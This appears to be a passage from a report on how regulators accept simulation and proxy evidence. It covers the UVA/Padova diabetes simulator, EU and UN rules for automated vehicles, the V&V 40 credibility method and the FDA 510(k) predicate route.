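People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. An overdose can push glucose so low that the patient has a seizure or dies, so developers want to test an algorithm thoroughly before trying it on patients.

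*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which the universities of Virginia and Padova built together. Its equations track glucose and insulin through the stomach, gut, liver, blood and tissues. The equations have 26 adjustable parameters, such as how strongly insulin reduces the liver's glucose production. Each virtual patient is one set of values for these parameters, and the researchers generated 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They also simulated the errors of three real glucose sensors and the way two real pumps deliver insulin.

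They checked the virtual patients against real ones by comparing how far a dose of insulin lowers glucose across the population. They also tried to reproduce glucose readings from children in a clinical trial, and used readings from adults in whom doctors had deliberately lowered glucose slightly.

Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 varied virtual patients represent the differences between people better than a small animal trial could. An animal is also a proxy for a human patient, so the FDA was choosing between two proxies, which is much easier than deciding whether a proxy can replace tests on the target.

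It also helped that researchers had spent decades measuring how people absorb glucose and respond to insulin, so they could fit the equations to human data. The algorithm interacts with the body only by reading the glucose level and controlling the flow of insulin. Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* that simulated trials of devices have benefited from a clearer understanding of how the device acts on the organ, while detailed simulations of drugs are less advanced. A self-driving car has to respond to a whole street, and nobody has a comparable set of 26 parameters for describing one.

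The FDA still required human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues say simulation must come before these trials but cannot replace them, because an algorithm that controls blood sugar well in virtual patients may not do so in real ones. By late October 2008, researchers had tested the system on five patients in Virginia, according to the University of Virginia (2008). In an early trial, automated control reduced the number of night-time episodes of low blood sugar from 23 to 5.

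Human trials also exposed a serious error in the simulator. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that real patients had low glucose much more often than virtual ones. Probably the best-known simulator that any medical regulator has accepted had therefore given false confidence about the most dangerous outcome. If the FDA had let it replace the human trials as well, the error would first have shown up in patients at home.

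*The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes the corrections in the simulator's 2013 version. The model now strengthens insulin's effect when glucose falls below a threshold, and it includes glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The researchers tested the first change on data from 32 people in whom doctors had lowered glucose to 50 mg/dl, well below the normal range. Engineers usually can't collect equivalent data for a car, because they can't make a collision with a pedestrian mild and reversible.

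The virtual patients changed as well. When the team built the 2008 version, the only reliable statistics it had on how the parameters vary came from adults without diabetes. It shifted the averages to represent people with diabetes, and shifted them again for children and adolescents, but assumed that the parameters varied in the same way in every group. The 2013 version still samples parameters but discards virtual patients whose physiology is implausible.

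The FDA accepted both versions for a single meal only. Dalla Man and colleagues point out that simulating several meals in a row would give unrealistic results, because the simulated patients' response to insulin never changes during the day. The same meal would produce the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, extended the simulator to a full day by adding this variation. According to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, its accepted uses now also include tests of glucose sensors and new types of insulin.

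Even a whole simulated day leaves out a lot of what patients do. Balmus and colleagues note that simulated trials generally omit dosing errors, other medicines and failure to follow the treatment. A new algorithm can also create conditions that the old data never included. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* warns that small sensor errors can look acceptable under the treatment that produced the data, yet lead to unsafe doses under a different one.

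### Simulated driving and vehicle approval

Vehicle regulators give simulation a smaller role, because developers can usually test the real car instead. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) explain in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* that for a simulated test to earn "certification credit", and so count towards approval, the developer must justify treating the simulator as a trustworthy replica of both the vehicle and its surroundings.

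The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle rules that many countries outside Europe also use, presented its New Assessment/Test Method in 2021. The method combines simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. For simulation, its guidelines cover what the tool can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the vehicle and conditions in question. The method is a framework for writing regulations and sets no minimum mileage or number of tests.

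*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) turned similar principles into law for fully automated vehicles. One part covers the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the set of programs used for simulated tests. The regulation also names test scenarios, such as another car cutting in or a stationary obstacle that appears when the car in front changes lane.

European rules on replacing other approval tests with computer models explicitly require a paired test, in which the manufacturer runs a physical test and compares its result with the model's. This works well for checking the strength of a bracket, but for a driving system, one matching result would be very weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in the thousands of other scenarios it is supposed to cover.

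Until this year, the EU allowed manufacturers to register only 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user, but adds tests specific to parking. Testers place an obstacle in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and near the top of a downward ramp, and send moving objects across the car's path. The car is limited to 30 km/h and can stop from that speed in about five metres on a dry surface, so testers can run these scenarios without much danger.

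In the parking tests, the manufacturer specifies the obstacle, a weakness that better simulation would not fix. The regulation calls the obstacle the "smallest relevant object" and defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A manufacturer whose cameras miss toddlers could in principle specify a larger child and pass. However, the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios, so a good authority would notice that the system misses toddlers.

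On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but each country has to write it into national law. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft in January.

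Accounts differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says roughly a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says January 2027. January is more plausible for No. 185, since countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation. No. 185 was therefore probably adopted but not yet in force in early December 2026.

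| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Proof required for simulation | Physical testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN assessment method | Guidance | Capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose | Track and road, no fixed amount |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Documented credibility assessment | Named scenarios |
| EU parking amendment | In force since March | As above | Added parking scenarios, up to 30 km/h |
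| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted | Evidence that the simulation is credible | Track and road, justified in a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the new rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests. The amount of track and road testing needed therefore depends largely on the manufacturer's argument and on how sceptical the assessor is.

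Manufacturers must show that their track and road tests are credible too, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is sensible because a foam dummy on rails is also a proxy, and a week of road tests in Arizona is weak evidence of how a system will drive in Norway.

The new rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Neither track tests nor simulation can realistically show this for fatal crashes, so manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles on the road and report what happens. That seems right, but it means the public takes part in the last stage of testing.

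### How much proof a simulation needs

None of these vehicle rules gives a formula for how accurate a simulator must be. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a method for deciding this in its V&V 40 standard. ASME wrote the standard for computer models of medical devices, and the FDA based its 2023 guidance on the same approach, but the method can also be applied to cars.

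The developer first states the question that the evidence will be used to answer, and then the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence there will be. Next, the developer rates the model's influence on the decision and the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Together these determine the model risk, and a higher risk requires more rigorous proof. The developer then sets targets for factors such as input accuracy, calculation error and agreement with real tests.

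Suppose the question is whether a car driving at up to 50 km/h will stop for a child who steps out 20 metres ahead. The table applies the method to several uses of a simulator. The ratings are illustrative.

| Use of the simulator | Influence | Harm if wrong | Reasonable proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning how smoothly the car brakes at traffic lights | High | Low | A few comparisons with the real car |
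| Choosing extra scenarios for an already thorough track test | Low | High | Evidence that it finds some real failures |
| Filling in speeds between those tested on the track | Medium | High | Paired tests across the whole range of speeds |
| Providing all the evidence for icy roads | High | High | Paired tests on ice, and separate checks of the tyre model and sensors |

The same simulator could easily be good enough for the first use and useless for the last.

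In the third use, if the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it stops from 50 km/h in about 18 metres, 2 metres short of the child. If paired tests on a dry track show that the simulated distance is never wrong by more than half a metre, the 2-metre margin is comfortably larger than the error. But on a wet road where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², it would need 28 metres to stop and would hit the child at about 29 km/h. The dry-track tests don't show how accurately the simulator predicts stopping distance on a wet road. V&V 40 treats this as a separate issue, called applicability, and requires the developer to explain why the conditions of the comparison are relevant to the conditions of use.

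The method's main weakness is that the developer supplies the ratings. A company that wants to avoid expensive paired tests has a reason to rate its simulator's influence as low. A regulator could check the rating by asking whether the evidence would still justify approval without the simulated results. If it wouldn't, the simulator's influence is high, even if the developer rated it low.

V&V 40 also can't help when nobody can run the paired tests it calls for, as with a reactor accident. The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or physiology but not those that learn purely from data, so it would exclude a learned world model of traffic.

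### Equivalence to an older device

The FDA's 510(k) route is a much older and more widely used way of accepting evidence from another system. A manufacturer compares a new medical device with a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety question, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

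The predicate is a proxy whose history stands in for the history the new device lacks. The comparison is closer to the feature matching in the NIST process than to a proven-in-use argument. A predicate doesn't need a good safety record or any formal proof that it is safe. The first predicates were devices on sale before 1976, when Congress introduced the system, and most had never had a safety review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the process as focused on equivalence rather than safety. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, agreed in 2011 and recommended replacing the process.

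A device cleared this way can become the predicate for the next, and small differences can accumulate along the chain. A well-known example is the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal cup, which the FDA cleared without a clinical trial. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In a 2013 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates back more than five decades, through 95 earlier devices.

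One hip implant can't show how common the problem is. In a more systematic study, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Kadakia and colleagues examined devices that had come through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Among those whose predicates they could identify, 44% had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. The devices were about six times as likely to have such a predicate as matched devices without a Class I recall. This is strong evidence that a predicate's safety record matters, yet the law doesn't require a good one. The association doesn't prove that the predicates' faults carried over, because some technologies are harder to make safe, which would affect both old and new versions.

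AI makes the comparison harder. Most AI devices authorised by the FDA came through this route. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger mapped their predicates in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023, and found that more than a third had a direct predicate with no AI. Among radiology devices, the AI's task often changed along the chain. A program that outlines an organ could thus be the predicate for one that measures it, which could then be the predicate for one that flags disease. Each step sounds modest, but the last program can miss a tumour, a risk that the first didn't carry because it wasn't meant to look for tumours.

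Defenders of the route point out that serious recalls are rare. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calculated in 2010 that fewer than 0.5% of the 510(k) submissions in his study had led to a Class I recall. Many of those recalls came from problems, such as manufacturing faults, that a clinical trial before release would probably have missed. The FDA can also demand laboratory or clinical data where a difference from the earlier device matters. Requiring a full trial for every slightly altered catheter would delay improvements that help patients.

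This is a reasonable defence of the route for small changes to simple devices. It is weaker for complicated devices, because Hall's percentage includes many low-risk products and a device can perform badly for years without being recalled. In 2023 the FDA proposed that manufacturers choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, which would address the most obvious flaw. Regulators could also limit the drift by comparing a new device with several earlier devices in its chain of predicates instead of only the most recent one.

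### The legal standing of the NIST process

The NIST process has no legal force. Cybersecurity White Paper 31, which describes it, is neither a regulation nor a technical standard. NIST doesn't approve vehicles or medical devices, so a developer who completed all five phases would still have to persuade whichever regulator does. That regulator would probably ask how closely the proxy and the real system must agree and what counts as a pass, neither of which the white paper specifies.

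NIST's more recent work on AI testing doesn't appear to fill these gaps. Its *Outline* (2025) sets out a proposed standard for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI, but doesn't develop the idea of testing one system in place of another. It mainly defines terms and helps organisations match their tests to their objectives. It is deliberately general because NIST considers the methods too new and changeable to prescribe. NIST planned to turn the outline into a full draft and submit it to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards, where NIST would have no more say than any other contributor.
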